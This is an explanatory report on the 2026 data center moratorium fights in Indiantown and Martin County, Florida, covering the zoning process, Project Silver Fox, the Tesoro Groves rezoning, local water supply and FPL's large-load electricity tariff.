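# The data center moratoriums of Indiantown and Martin County, Florida

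## Indiantown, Martin County and how a Florida moratorium is made

On October 27, 2026, the commissioners of Martin County, Florida, voted 4-0 for a one-year moratorium, or temporary halt, on new data center development, as Sutton reported in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development* (2026). On September 1, the council of Indiantown, a village in the county, had voted 4-1 to delay a moratorium of its own until it received legal advice, as the local public radio station WQCS reported in *Indiantown council delays data center moratorium, fires village manager* (2026). The council took up the question again in November.

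### The village

Indiantown lies inland in western Martin County, 22 miles southwest of Stuart, the county seat, and 12 miles east of Port Mayaca on Lake Okeechobee. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *Florida Population Estimates by County and Municipality* (2025) puts the population at 6,704 in April 2025, up from 6,560 at the 2020 census.

The Seminole had a trading post at Indiantown in the nineteenth century and a railroad came through in 1924, but Indiantown became a municipality only on December 31, 2017, under a special state law that residents had to approve in a referendum. It was the first new municipality in Martin County in more than 40 years, according to the Village of Indiantown. Voters elected its first council in March 2018. Until then, the county commission had decided what people could build there.

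Five council members now make those decisions, each elected by the whole village instead of by district. One of them serves as mayor. Under the village charter, the mayor chairs the meetings and acts as ceremonial head of the village, according to South Central Florida Life's *Indiantown village council appoints new mayor and vice mayor*. A hired village manager, whom the Village of Indiantown describes as its chief executive, runs the village day to day, and a village attorney advises the council on what it may lawfully do. During the dispute, Wade Vose, the attorney for eight years, resigned on August 18, but he was still giving advice on September 1, when the council fired the manager, Taryn Kryzda.

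Much of the local economy depends on seasonal farming. The village also has industrial land, and Silver Fox 606, one of the companies that wants to build a data center, owns property in the heavy industrial (HI) district. Rory Greenberg, who owns the land proposed for a data center, told the council on September 1 that the project would pay for enough cleanup to take the property off the Environmental Protection Agency's National Priorities List, the federal register of the most seriously contaminated sites. In 2026 the village annexed Tesoro Groves, a 5,722-acre property tied to the utility Florida Power & Light. The annexation added almost nine square miles to a village that had covered about 14.

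### The county

Martin County had 166,281 residents in April 2025, about 4 percent of them in Indiantown. A board of five elected commissioners governs the county.

Martin County is known for limiting growth, and the people who spoke against data centers in August 2026 appealed to that reputation. One resident thanked the commissioners for "trying to really work on keeping the overdevelopment in check" (WQCS, *Martin County moves forward with data center moratorium*). Another, Ann Vandersteel, feared that developers would turn "my beautiful rural Martin County" into a data center campus (WPTV, *Martin County eyes pause on data center development*).

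Population figures partly support the reputation. Between 2020 and 2025 the county grew by 5.0 percent, while Florida as a whole grew by 8.5 percent and St. Lucie County, next door to the north, by nearly 20 percent. But slow growth is weak evidence of strict rules, because Palm Beach County, to the south and more than nine times as populous, grew by only 4.3 percent. The differences within Martin County are more suggestive. The population rose by 3.2 percent in the area where the commissioners control land use, while Stuart, which does its own zoning, grew by 18 percent and took in two of every five new county residents. Some of Stuart's growth may reflect annexed land rather than new building, so the comparison is tentative.

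### Two governments, two sets of rules

The county commissioners control land use only in the unincorporated county, which is all the land outside any municipality. Most of the county's people live there, 135,549 in 2025. Indiantown, Stuart and three smaller towns each plan and zone the land within their own limits, so a county moratorium does not apply there. Some counties write this limit into the measure itself. Flagler County, farther up the coast, paused new data centers "in unincorporated Flagler County," according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

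This is why residents who wanted a pause had to win one from both the county commission and the village council. Silver Fox 606's property is inside Indiantown, where the commission has no vote on zoning. *Martin County commissioners explore options to stop proposed data center* (Breckenridge, 2026) covers a developer's proposal to the county for a data center of nearly one million square feet, over which the council has no say. When the county's pause took effect in late October, it did not protect Indiantown, and the village had not yet held the first vote on its own ordinance.

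When a municipality annexes land, zoning power over that land passes from the county to the municipality. Tesoro Groves had already been annexed when the county commissioners began to discuss a moratorium, so they had no zoning power over its 5,722 acres.

### What the rules regulate

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence. Small ones have existed for decades and attract little notice. The argument in Martin County is mostly about hyperscale data centers, which are very large, often over a million square feet, and can draw as much electricity as a town.

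"Hyperscale" has no fixed legal meaning, so each local government that wants to stop large data centers has to decide what counts as large. Most that set a threshold base it on electricity demand. Palm Beach County treats a data center as "large-scale" if its peak demand will be 50 megawatts (50 million watts) or more. The county adds up the demand across a whole site so that a developer cannot get under the threshold by splitting one project into several, as Brutus (2026) explained in *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data*.

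Palm Beach County's staff report *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026) compares moratoriums around the state. Leon, Holmes and Walton counties use the same 50-megawatt threshold as Palm Beach, but Bay County uses 5 megawatts and Pasco County 2.5. Clay, Nassau, Jackson and Citrus counties set no power threshold, so their moratoriums cover anything that meets their definition of a data center. A 20-megawatt project could go forward under the Palm Beach moratorium but would have to wait in Pasco.

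Two layers of ordinary planning law underlie any such measure. The upper layer is the comprehensive plan, which Florida requires every county and municipality to have. It is the local government's long-range policy for growth, and it sets out which land uses belong in each area and the roads, water and other services they need. The lower layer is the land development regulations, the binding local rules on what an owner may build where. A familiar example is a zoning code, which divides the land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each.

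These lists are central to Silver Fox 606's case. Its attorney, Ethan Loeb, told the council on September 1 that the village's regulations already make a data center a permitted use in the HI district. An owner may build a permitted use by meeting the written standards, without first persuading the council that the use belongs there. If Loeb is right, the council cannot reject the project just because residents dislike it. It would have to change the rule or suspend it with a moratorium.

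Large properties are often zoned through a planned unit development, or PUD, in which the landowner and the local government agree on custom rules for one site, covering the uses allowed and how they will be arranged. Indiantown's largest example is Tesoro Groves, which is more than half the size of the existing village. The council unanimously approved a PUD for the entire property in the spring of 2026 after hours of public comment, according to WQCS's *Indiantown council approves Tesoro Groves PUD after debate over data center concerns* (2026). Some residents feared that the agreement would lead to a data center.

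### From a motion to an ordinance

Vose said in late August that any moratorium ordinance "is a land development regulation," so a council has to adopt it through the same process as the rest of the zoning code. *Indiantown sets special meeting to discuss data center moratorium*, from WQCS, reported the remarks. That classification also matters under SB 180, a 2025 state law that restricts new local land use rules as well as moratoriums. Developers argue that SB 180 forbids a pause on data centers, while local officials who want one point to SB 484, a 2026 law on large data centers.

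The process begins when a majority of the governing body directs its lawyers and planners to start work on an ordinance. A request from a resident or a single member is not enough. Martin County's commissioners gave that direction on August 25, when they passed a motion by Edward Ciampi for staff to propose a one-year pause. Stacey Hetherington, who cast the only vote against, wanted a presentation on the subject first.

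In Indiantown the same step required a separate meeting. Councilmember Janet Hernandez raised the idea in the same week, but it was not on the agenda, and Vose advised the council to give any such direction formally, under an agenda item. The members agreed unanimously to hold a special meeting on September 1. That meeting came near the start of the process, although much of the public argument treated it as the decision on whether Indiantown would have a moratorium. Even if the vote had gone the other way, the village would have needed further meetings and public notice before it could adopt an ordinance.

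The next step is to draft the text, which has to specify which data centers it covers and for how long. A year is the usual length in Florida, though the Palm Beach staff report lists six months in Bay County, 18 months in Leon, and a pause in Miami-Dade that lasts until the county adopts permanent rules. Drafters also prepare for a lawsuit. The ordinance that Clay County (2026) drew up in June contains a severability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. Such a clause would be of some use in Indiantown, where Loeb had told the council to expect a suit if it approved a pause.

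The government must then advertise the proposal so that landowners and residents know when they can speak. In Palm Beach County, this requires a separate vote on permission to advertise, which the staff report lists before the zoning commission's review and the first reading. Vose told Indiantown's council that its process also included "certain advertising requirements." If a government skips a required notice, opponents can argue against the ordinance on procedural grounds.

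In the village, the planning and zoning board, which advises on land use proposals, also reviews a draft before the council can adopt it. In April 2026, the board considered newly annexed land with possible industrial uses. Susan Gibbs-Thomas, who then also sat on the council, voted no because she worried that it would be too late to object by the time details arrived. Scott Watson, another board member, thought the village could become the richest city in Florida within ten years, as WQCS (2026) reported.

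After that, the elected body votes twice in public, at meetings called the first and second readings. The first vote moves the ordinance forward, and the second adopts it. The interval gives the public another chance to comment and the members a chance to change their minds. Flagler County held its second vote on August 3, about three weeks after the first, which Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County advances 12-month data center moratorium* (2026) covered in mid-July. When Indiantown returned to the question in the fall, its council scheduled the readings two weeks apart, on November 5 and November 19, according to Breckenridge's *Indiantown sets November 5 meeting for data center moratorium* (2026).

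An adopted ordinance does not bind anyone until its effective date. Some ordinances specify that date, but Clay County's says only that it takes effect "as prescribed by Florida general law," which for a county ordinarily means when the clerk files it with the Department of State. This can happen quickly, and Martin County's moratorium was taking effect within two days of the vote.

The county took nine weeks to get from Ciampi's motion to the second reading. That is fast for a zoning change, but developers with projects nearly ready could see the pause coming and file first. One developer applied before the October 27 vote, and Breckenridge (2026) reported in *Data center still under consideration as Martin County moratorium takes effect* that the county kept the application under consideration. Local governments can use a measure called zoning in progress, which is meant to close this gap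 by holding new applications while staff write the new rules. Hernandez had asked for one in August, in the same remarks in which she proposed that Indiantown look into a moratorium.

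## The first data center plans in Indiantown, up to July 2026

### The county's offer to large data centers

On December 2, 2025, less than eleven months before they paused data centers, Martin County's commissioners voted 3-2 to adopt an economic development toolkit, a package of six programs meant to attract business investment. Most of the package concerns manufacturers, but in its *Economic Development Toolkit*, Martin County (2025) also offered to consider a "payment in lieu of taxes" for any data center of 100 megawatts or more. This means the company pays a negotiated sum instead of its ordinary property tax. The threshold is twice the one Palm Beach County uses to define a large-scale data center.

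It is hard to tell how much a developer could save. The toolkit caps the grant to any one business at $1 million, but it also lets the county negotiate "alternatives in lieu of taxes with no maximum benefit." Staff would work out the figures for each project, and the commissioners would have to approve them. The county's economic trust fund held only an estimated $1.3 million to $1.6 million at the time, so a large data center had more to gain from the tax arrangement than from a cash grant.

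This account of the debate comes from Citizen Portal's *Martin County adopts economic development toolkit in 3–2 vote* (2025), a machine-written summary that garbles some names. Opponents, including Commissioner Vargas, warned of "corporate welfare" and doubted that the county could recover its money from a company that broke its promises. They also asked whether Indiantown and the rest of western Martin County had the water and power lines for large data centers. Staff and some speakers replied that modern data centers often use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. Several speakers from Indiantown urged the commissioners to adopt the package for the sake of jobs.

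Stacey Hetherington voted yes, as did the commissioner who made the motion for the incentives. The summary calls that commissioner "Campey," presumably Edward Ciampi, who made the motion for the moratorium the following August.

The two measures can coexist because a pause on applications does not repeal an incentive. Repealing the incentive would be fairly simple, though. According to Martin County's *Business Impact Estimate* for the accompanying ordinance, the county code only refers to the toolkit, and the commissioners can amend the toolkit by resolution.

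### Project Silver Fox

By the December vote, Silver Fox 606 had owned its 606 acres in Indiantown for about six months. Boyd reported in *Industrial Project Slated for 606-Acre Martin County Parcel* that Silver Fox bought the land from Tampa Farm Services. The price was $17.5 million, according to *Q&A* (Mudd, 2026), a radio host's column on the region's data center proposals.

The buyer had existed only since April 2025. WPTV's *Who's behind the massive data center planned for Indiantown?* found a single manager listed in state business records, Nelson Ferreira, who owns a construction business in nearby Juno Beach. County records showed a mortgage securing up to $35 million, of which the lender advanced $12 million in June 2025. Neither set of records named the company that would run the computers.

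That story, from February 2026, was the station's first on the project, although village staff had discussed it at a public meeting in May 2025. The village had not posted the application on its website, so WPTV had to file a public records request to see it.

The records described a campus of about 2 million square feet at 13820 Silver Fox Road, with four data center buildings, an AI laboratory, an electrical substation and two lakes. WPTV's *Proposed data center in Indiantown would impact wetlands and protected species* reported that about 300 people would work there, 248 of them in the data center buildings. The applicant had based those numbers on staffing at a Google data center in The Dalles, Oregon. Google did not reply when WPTV asked whether it was involved, and the use of its staffing figures is weak evidence that it was, since any developer could have used them. Mudd put the construction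 jobs at 400.

Wetlands cover about 230 of the 606 acres, and officials from the regional water management district had seen wood storks, sandhill cranes and a bald eagle's nest there. The sources disagree about how much of the wetland the campus would have destroyed. WPTV reported that the developer would build on 200 acres of it. Mudd noted that the plan used only 296 acres of the property and supposed the wetlands might be among the land left alone. The 310 undeveloped acres could have included all the wetlands, but these figures do not show where the buildings would have stood.

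The property already had industrial zoning, which was a large advantage for the developer, Silver Fox 606, because it did not have to ask the council to rezone farmland. The real estate firm Avison Young had advertised the property for "light & heavy industrial uses" in *13820 SW Silver Fox Lane*, suggesting large distribution centers and outdoor storage. The developer did need approval of a master site plan, the drawing that fixes the general layout of a large project. In mid-March village staff were still reviewing that plan, and Mudd expected at least three public hearings if it went forward.

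The hearings never took place. Silver Fox 606 withdrew the application by formal request to the village manager on a Wednesday in late April, apparently April 29. The project had faced strong local opposition, but WPTV's *Indiantown proposed data center plans scrapped as village sets record straight* gave no reason for the withdrawal. The company kept the land and submitted a smaller, "waterless" design in September, according to WIOD's *Indiantown Project Silver Fox Data Center Proposal Re-Submitted With Changes* (2026).

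### The Superfund site is a different property

Indiantown's site on the National Priorities List, the federal Superfund program's list of the worst toxic waste sites, is the former Florida Steel mill. The mill site covers 151.6 acres at 18300 Warfield Boulevard, according to EPA's *Fifth Five-Year Review Report for Florida Steel Corp. Superfund Site* (2021). Its address, acreage and chain of owners all differ from those of the Silver Fox land. Rory Greenberg's promise in September to clean up contaminated land has made the two properties easy to confuse. His remarks fit the mill, although WQCS identified him only as the owner of land where someone had proposed a data center.

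The mill ran from 1970 to 1982 and left metals and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in the soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the site on the list in 1983. Over the next 13 years, the steel company hauled away thousands of tons of contaminated dust, burned the PCBs out of the worst soil, and sealed the treated waste in a lined landfill of about six acres. The company, now called Gerdau Ameristeel, will own the landfill permanently.

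Groundwater has been harder to clean up. A pumping and treatment system started in 1997, but a wildfire destroyed most of its spray equipment in 2009 and it has not run since. In 2021, sodium levels in some wells still exceeded the cleanup standard. The site's contractor favored letting the contamination decline naturally under monitoring, while Florida's project manager said that "lingering exceedances and migration remain unaddressed." Anyone promising to get the property off the federal list would have to deal with the groundwater contamination.

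Legal restrictions on the land rule out homes, schools, farming and use of the groundwater, but they allow industry. An earlier owner planned to store natural gas there, according to the EPA's *Site Redevelopment Profile*. When the land came up for sale again in 2021, the Business Development Board of Martin County's *Floridian Industrial Parcel* advertised 145 acres of it for $12 million, with heavy industrial zoning, a fiber-optic network, reclaimed water and a Florida Power & Light (FPL) substation on the property. These features are useful to a data center, and few other buyers could use land under such restrictions.

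### Tesoro Groves

When Silver Fox 606 withdrew, the village was already considering a much larger tract. FPL had bought Tesoro Groves, on both sides of Southwest Kanner Highway, and Indiantown had annexed it. The land held sugarcane, wetlands, solar panels and a transmission line. It still had the county's agricultural zoning, so the village had to assign its own classification.

The village's long-range land use map already designated the property light industrial, which narrowed the council's choice to applying the standard light industrial district, known as straight zoning, or negotiating a planned unit development (PUD) with FPL. Ted Astolfi, a resident who heads the Economic Council of Martin County, argued that straight zoning would be "great for the business" but that a PUD would let the village attach safeguards and still widen its tax base. Deanna Freeman, the village's community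 development director, made much the same argument.

The planning and zoning board approved the PUD 3-2 on April 16, with Susan Gibbs-Thomas and Christa Miley voting no. Freeman had stressed that FPL was proposing no buildings and had no tenants, and that each phase would need a site plan approval later. WQCS's *Indiantown board advances rezoning on newly annexed land* quoted Gibbs-Thomas as saying that by that stage "the genie is already out of the bottle." Scott Watson predicted great wealth for the village because he expected the same future projects to multiply its tax base.

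Between the two meetings, opponents circulated a petition, *Protect South Florida's Water Supply*, which asked the council to wait until July 1, when SB 484, the state's data center law, would take effect. The petitioners feared that projects approved earlier would escape the law's protections. They also objected that nobody had completed an independent study of the effect on water. The petition collected at least 599 signatures.

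The council voted on April 30, apparently the day after Silver Fox 606 withdrew. Residents packed the chamber and spoke for hours. Daisy Sullivan asked the council to add a data center ban to the agreement, a change FPL would also have had to accept. The council unanimously approved the PUD without the ban.

Vernestine Williams-Palmer represents Booker Park, a historically Black neighborhood and the closest to the site. She explained her vote to Inside Climate News for its article *In Florida, an Agricultural Town in Need of an Economic Boost*. She felt that FPL had answered her environmental concerns, and she preferred its plan to hundreds of new houses. She still worried about data centers, and asked who would compensate her neighbors if one harmed their health.

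Gibbs-Thomas, who had dissented two weeks earlier, probably did not have a vote in the unanimous April 30 decision. WQCS described her as a councilwoman as well as a board member, but the petition lists five other people as the council, which has only five seats.

### What the Tesoro Groves agreement permits

The PUD allows the light industrial and utility uses that the village code permits. FPL's representative, Jaime Gentile, told the planning board that these include "data processing centers," along with research facilities, substations, solar energy and battery storage. A data center was therefore allowed from the start, although FPL had not applied to build one. Both FPL and its critics could cite the agreement in their favor. FPL later stated that "no project was greenlit through this process," and in the same statement named a data center as a possible use of the site.

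The agreement also limits how much FPL can build. Brian Nolan, a planner who spoke at the council meeting, put the limit at 2 million square feet, or less than 1 percent of the property, WQCS reported. The tract covers about 249 million square feet, so the limit would preserve most of it as open space. But 2 million square feet is also roughly the size of the Silver Fox campus, which would leave room for a hyperscale data center.

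Nolan also tied the figure to the traffic that general light industry would produce. If the agreement's limit is based on traffic instead of floor area, a data center might be allowed to exceed 2 million square feet, because it employs few people for its size. It is unclear from his remarks which measure applies.

The village would have to approve a final site plan for that phase before anyone could build, and the developer could reserve water, sewer and road capacity only after that approval. Gentile said that the council would review any future development. Taryn Kryzda, the village manager at the time, told WPTV that a data center would need the council's approval. She said FPL had so far indicated plans to build only a substation.

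How much protection this gives depends on what the council may consider during site plan review. For a permitted use, that review normally covers matters such as layout, drainage and utility capacity, not whether the council wants the use at all. Gibbs-Thomas therefore had reason to worry, and Sullivan's request for a ban mattered more than it might seem. The village still has some leverage because no capacity is reserved, so a project that needs more water than the village can supply cannot rely on the April vote to get it.

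Council member Karen Onsager tried to use that leverage in advance by pushing for a term requiring any "non-utility data center" on the site to pay a large deposit toward the village's water plant. Her wording would have covered an outside company's data center but apparently not one that FPL built for itself. After the vote, she told the audience that "the hysteria has got to stop."

### Why residents doubted the assurances

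Jean Wright, a resident, later told the council that people in Indiantown had heard for months that "there's no hyperscale or large load data centers coming." She did not say who had told them. Officials and FPL could defend the narrower claim that the village had approved no data center and FPL had not applied to build one. Wright was complaining about the broader claim, which residents had good reasons to doubt by the summer.

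At the May 2025 meeting where the Silver Fox project first came up, a village staff member said that it was "not the only inquiry for data centers that we've got right now." Anyone who found that remark a year later would have had trouble believing that no data centers were on the way. Residents had also just seen one company withdraw a plan for a 2-million-square-foot data center and the council approve another property for the same use, apparently on consecutive days.

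Information about the proposals was also hard to get. Silver Fox was named after the road beside the property, and WPTV reported that the code name kept the operator anonymous. Residents told Inside Climate News that most local leaders did not discuss the proposals outside council meetings. Even Williams-Palmer had only recently learned of them when she spoke to the outlet for its May story.

Language made matters worse for many people in the village. Linda Byczko, a retired school district administrator who lives on the outskirts, said that two-thirds of Indiantown's residents are Hispanic and many do not speak English, but that the council did nothing in Spanish. She believed that developers had picked a community that "can't defend themselves." Secrecy about buyers and tenants is common in large land deals and does not prove that anyone chose Indiantown for that reason, but it left people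 to work out what was planned for the village from zoning notices and public records requests. Eric Miller, a retired technology entrepreneur, said he spent ten hours a day reading documents and following the proposals.

Not everyone opposed the data centers. Jacquelyn Rawls, a 19-year-old nursing student, hoped new development would bring jobs and perhaps one day a hospital, so that she could stay in the village. Greg Braun, who runs the conservation group Guardians of Martin County, thought abandoned citrus groves might be suitable sites because the groves have little value as habitat and add little to the tax rolls. He wanted the village to compare sites and choose the least harmful, which would have required it to discuss the proposals openly and together.

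### Onsager's 90-day pause

By July, Onsager wanted more time too. She renewed an earlier request for a public workshop with outside experts and proposed that the village stop taking up data center applications for 90 days while the council gathered information. Village elections were approaching, and she did not think the new council's first act should be to "decide on a data center without any information."

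She worded the proposal to avoid SB 180's limits on moratoriums and new land use rules. She told the council that she was not proposing to amend the land development regulations or add any requirement to the application process. She said she only wanted time for "due diligence," according to WQCS's *Indiantown weighs next steps as data center proposals loom*.

The village attorney, Wade Vose, advised that an "administrative pause" would violate SB 180 whether it lasted 90 days or 12 months. Onsager's approach had two problems. A developer who applied during the 90 days would still have had to wait, whatever the council called the delay. And because the approach left the regulations unchanged, the council would have been holding up applications without an ordinance that authorized it.

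Mayor Carmine Dipaolo then said that the state legislature had given Indiantown more than $120 million and that the village was asking for more. That is about $18,000 per resident, much of it apparently for water systems that the village could not otherwise afford. "We're living on those grants," he said. Kryzda added that, in her experience, state and federal governments respond to local defiance by withholding funds. WQCS's account includes no example of Florida doing this over a data center pause, so the risk was speculative, but the village had so few taxpayers that it could hardly risk losing the grants.

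The council took the pause no further, but it did discuss the other part of Onsager's idea, a public information meeting with utility providers, data center experts and the South Florida Water Management District, which regulates large water withdrawals in the region. Members tentatively chose August 8, but the village had not yet put the meeting on its official calendar.

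## What large data centers would demand of local water, power and budgets

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and its water use depends mostly on how the operator removes that heat. In evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a tower, where part of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator has to replace the lost water constantly. A closed loop instead sends its liquid through an outdoor radiator cooled by fans, and it needs little new water once the pipes are full.

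A data center in Indiantown running steadily at 100 megawatts, the size at which Martin County offered in its toolkit to negotiate over taxes, would lose roughly 940,000 gallons of water a day from its cooling towers if evaporation removed all its heat. It would give off 2,400 megawatt-hours of heat a day, and removing each megawatt-hour takes about 390 gallons. The operator would need more water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

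Opponents often cite a larger figure. Inside Climate News reported that hyperscale data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a town of up to 50,000 people. This is a general industry figure, not an estimate for any project in Indiantown. By the same arithmetic, that much water corresponds to more than 500 megawatts of evaporative cooling, so the figure is plausible for a very large campus but far too high for a small one or one with a true closed loop.

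Closed loops can need more electricity, though. Fans cannot cool a liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so many systems add chillers, which work like large air conditioners, for hot weather. A chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity would draw 25 megawatts to cool a 100-megawatt load. That is close to a worst case, because some newer computers tolerate warm liquid and the chillers need not run all year. In Vineland, New Jersey, the developer of a 300-megawatt data center plans to use more than 400 fans, with a misting spray on very hot days, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. The same design would probably need its spray much more often in Florida.

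"Closed loop" can also refer to only the liquid that touches the computers. That liquid may pass its heat to a second circuit, which evaporates water outdoors. To know how much water a project will use, a council therefore has to ask how the heat finally reaches the air, and then write a limit on water use into the agreement.

Fort Meade, a small city 110 miles northwest of Indiantown, has tried to limit water use at a planned data center of 4.4 million square feet. Its agreement with the developer calls for a closed loop with no discharge and caps the use of drinking water. Trucks may still have to remove the old water and bring in new water, and nobody has specified how much or how often, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer to building Florida's first hysperscale AI* (2026). Christina Reichert, a lawyer with the environmental group Earthjustice, doubts that the data center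 can operate under the cap. She said every existing AI data center uses significantly more water, including those with closed loops, though a single counterexample would refute that claim. Even if she is wrong, the cap would be hard to enforce, because a city would find it very hard to shut down a finished data center for using too much water.

### What Indiantown's utility can supply

The village utility has a permit to pump 1.17 million gallons of water a day and a plant that can treat 1.29 million, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Public Supply Utility Summaries* (2021). Recent use is about half the permitted amount. The district's *Water Demand Projections* (2026), a draft for its next regional plan, puts the population served in 2024 at 6,410 and average use at 94 gallons per person per day, or about 600,000 gallons a day. The Village of Indiantown's undated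 web page *water source* gives a lower range of 400,000 to 500,000 gallons.

By the district's numbers, the village has a little under 570,000 gallons of treated water a day to spare, because the permit counts raw water and some is lost in treatment. A 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling would need well over that. A closed-loop data center with 300 employees might need only several thousand gallons a day for drinking, washing and toilets, which the utility could easily provide.

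The spare water may not last. The district now expects the utility to serve 11,650 people by 2030, an increase of more than 80 percent in six years. In its 2021 draft, it expected fewer than 8,500 even in 2045. If each person keeps using 94 gallons a day, demand would reach 1.1 million gallons a day in 2030 and pass the permitted amount by 2035, even without a data center. The permit expires in 2029, so the village will have to apply for a new one in any case.

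In March 2025, the village asked the state for $22.5 million toward a larger water plant that could produce 2 million gallons a day. It planned to finish the plant in November 2027. In the Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025), the village called its water system "obsolete and failing" and said the new plant would serve growth as well as current residents, citing a recent boom in developer interest.

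Even with a bigger plant, the village's permit would still limit how much water it could withdraw. The plant would use reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane to remove salt and other impurities and leaves concentrated waste that the village would pump down a deep well. To produce 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, the village would therefore have to withdraw more than 2 million, well above the 1.17 million in its permit.

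Treated sewage is another possible source of cooling water. Mudd listed easy access to water that could be reclaimed among the attractions of the first Silver Fox proposal, and the district put the village's reclaimed-water capacity at 750,000 gallons a day. The actual supply is probably smaller, because the utility delivers only 600,000 gallons of drinking water a day and some of that goes onto lawns instead of into sewers. Reclaimed water could replace part of the drinking water that evaporative cooling would use at a 100-megawatt data center, but probably not all of it.

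### The Floridan aquifer and the water district's permits

The petition against the Tesoro Groves rezoning, *Protect South Florida's Water Supply*, focused on the Floridan aquifer, a deep layer of water-bearing rock. As of the district's 2021 summary, Indiantown took no water from that aquifer, and all of its permitted supply came from the surficial aquifer, the shallow layer nearest the surface. The village's web page refers to an "artesian aquifer," which usually means a deeper, pressurized one, but the district's permit records are better evidence.

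The petitioners had a stronger point about much of the rest of the county. Martin County Utilities, which serves most residents of the unincorporated area, blends about 69 percent Floridan water with 31 percent shallow water. It is also drilling two more Floridan wells, according to Martin County's *Tropical Farms Water Treatment Plant Enhancement*. Indiantown's choice of reverse osmosis suggests that it may also drill down to the Floridan. The aquifer is brackish in this part of the county, which is why neighboring utilities treat its water the same way.

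The South Florida Water Management District has so far not predicted a water shortage. In a presentation for its 2026 plan, it told utilities and other interested parties that properly designed and managed wellfields "appear able to meet 2045 demands." It based that conclusion on a computer model of the aquifer, using demand forecasts from its 2021 plan that predate Project Silver Fox by four years. The result is reassuring about ordinary growth, but it does not test the effect of several hyperscale data centers drawing on the same wells.

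The district would study that effect only when someone asked to pump the water. In July 2026 it told the public radio station WLRN that it must stay neutral until a project applies for a permit to use groundwater or surface water (*Water supply concerns remain top hindrance for AI data centers*, 2026). Under SB 484, its governing board must hold a hearing before it issues such a permit to a data center of 50 megawatts or more.

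Local officials can therefore face a zoning vote before anyone has examined a project's water use. Palm Beach County was in that position in July with Project Tango, a proposed data center near the Everglades. County staff had written that the cooling method had "not been determined," and the water district had received no permit application, according to Inside Climate News' *An AI Data Center at the Edge of the Everglades*. The petitioners complained that nobody had completed an independent water study for Tesoro Groves, but in Florida the zoning vote normally comes before such a study. A council must then either vote without the evidence or ask the developer to pay for a study early.

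The fairest way to judge a data center's water use on farmland is to compare it with what the farm used. In its regional plan, the South Florida Water Management District (2021) expected the area to lose 12,369 acres of citrus by 2045, which would cut demand by 14.5 million gallons a day, or almost 1,200 gallons a day per acre. At that rate, 800 acres of irrigated citrus use as much water as evaporative cooling for a 100-megawatt data center. This comparison helps developers more on working farmland than on abandoned groves, which nobody is irrigating. Farm wells and canals also do not feed the village's treatment plant.

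### How a large load connects to the grid

FPL moves bulk electricity through the region on 500-kilovolt transmission lines. A house receives power at a few hundred volts from a transformer on its street, but a hyperscale data center takes it at 69 kilovolts or more from a transmission substation and lowers the voltage on its own property. According to a village staff report that Inside Climate News described, the first Silver Fox plan called for four transmission feeds serving only the campus, four transformers that the customer would own, and two feeders that worked independently of each other. Independent feeders allow a data center to keep running when one fails.

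The terms are in FPL's large-load tariff, a published schedule of prices and conditions that took effect on January 1, 2026. The Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approved it as part of a wider rate settlement. The Florida Office of Public Counsel's *Notice of Administrative Appeal* (2026) has the full text attached. The tariff covers any new load of at least 50 megawatts with a load factor (average use as a share of peak use) of at least 85 percent. Few businesses other than data centers use so much power so steadily.

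Before FPL signs a service contract, the customer must pay for engineering studies of how its load would affect the grid. It must then accept the results and pay toward the lines and equipment that connect it. FPL decides what kind of power plant to build for the new demand and where to put it.

The tariff has two versions, and one applies only in three zones near FPL's 500-kilovolt lines: Sunbreak in St. Lucie County, Sugar in Palm Beach County, and "Tesoro in Martin County." FPL had chosen Tesoro for loads of 50 megawatts or more about four months before Indiantown's council rezoned Tesoro Groves. The tariff is much stronger evidence that FPL had data centers in mind than anything in the zoning agreement. Village officials could still have been right that FPL had no tenants, since a utility can prepare a site before it has a customer.

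It is less clear whether the Silver Fox property would qualify, because the tariff covers areas "in the vicinity of" Tesoro without drawing a boundary. Customers outside the three zones pay under the second version, and FPL calculates their cost of new generation case by case. The three zones together can take up to 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts), and FPL will close the first version to new customers once that much has been reserved.

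### Who pays for new power plants

The table applies the prices for the Tesoro zone to a steady 100-megawatt load.

| Charge | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Base charge | $669 | $669 |
| Demand, for the use of the existing system | $14.61 per kilowatt | $1,461,000 |
| Incremental generation, for new power plants | $11.67 per kilowatt | $1,167,000 |
| Energy, not including fuel | 0.758 cents per kilowatt-hour | $553,000 |
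| Total before fuel and other charges | | about $3.18 million |

That comes to about $38 million a year, including $14 million for new generation. A developer would also have a reason to prefer evaporative cooling, because an extra 25 megawatts for chillers would add nearly $8 million a year in demand and generation charges alone.

The main risk to other customers is that FPL builds a power plant for a data center that closes early or never reaches its planned size. The tariff addresses this risk with a minimum bill. A customer must sign up for at least 20 years. After a period to build up to full size, it must pay the full generation charge and at least 70 percent of the demand charge, even if its computers sit idle. In a July 2026 presentation, FPL (2026) said that a customer leaving early would immediately owe the generation charges for the rest of the 20 years. A 100-megawatt customer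 that left after five years would owe an exit fee of $210 million.

FPL also requires customers to guarantee their generation charges in advance. Those with a credit rating of at least BBB, the lowest investment grade, must guarantee five years of charges, and all others must guarantee ten. For a 100-megawatt customer, that is $70 million or $140 million. Even the smaller sum is four times what Silver Fox 606 paid for its land. Unless Silver Fox has a wealthy parent company, it would probably need a large technology company to sign the electricity contract, so it matters who would eventually operate the data center.

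FPL says these terms make data centers pay 100 percent of the cost of the new generation they need, as state law requires. It also argues that large customers help other customers by sharing the system's fixed costs. A 100-megawatt customer would pay $17.5 million a year through the demand charge, which supports that argument if serving the customer adds less than that to FPL's other costs.

But the protection is less complete than "100 percent" suggests. FPL and the commission set the $11.67 charge before anyone had built the plants. If construction costs more than they assumed, the commission can raise the charge, but not retroactively. Power plants also commonly last longer than 20 years, so if a data center left when its contract ended, FPL's other customers could be paying for a plant they did not need.

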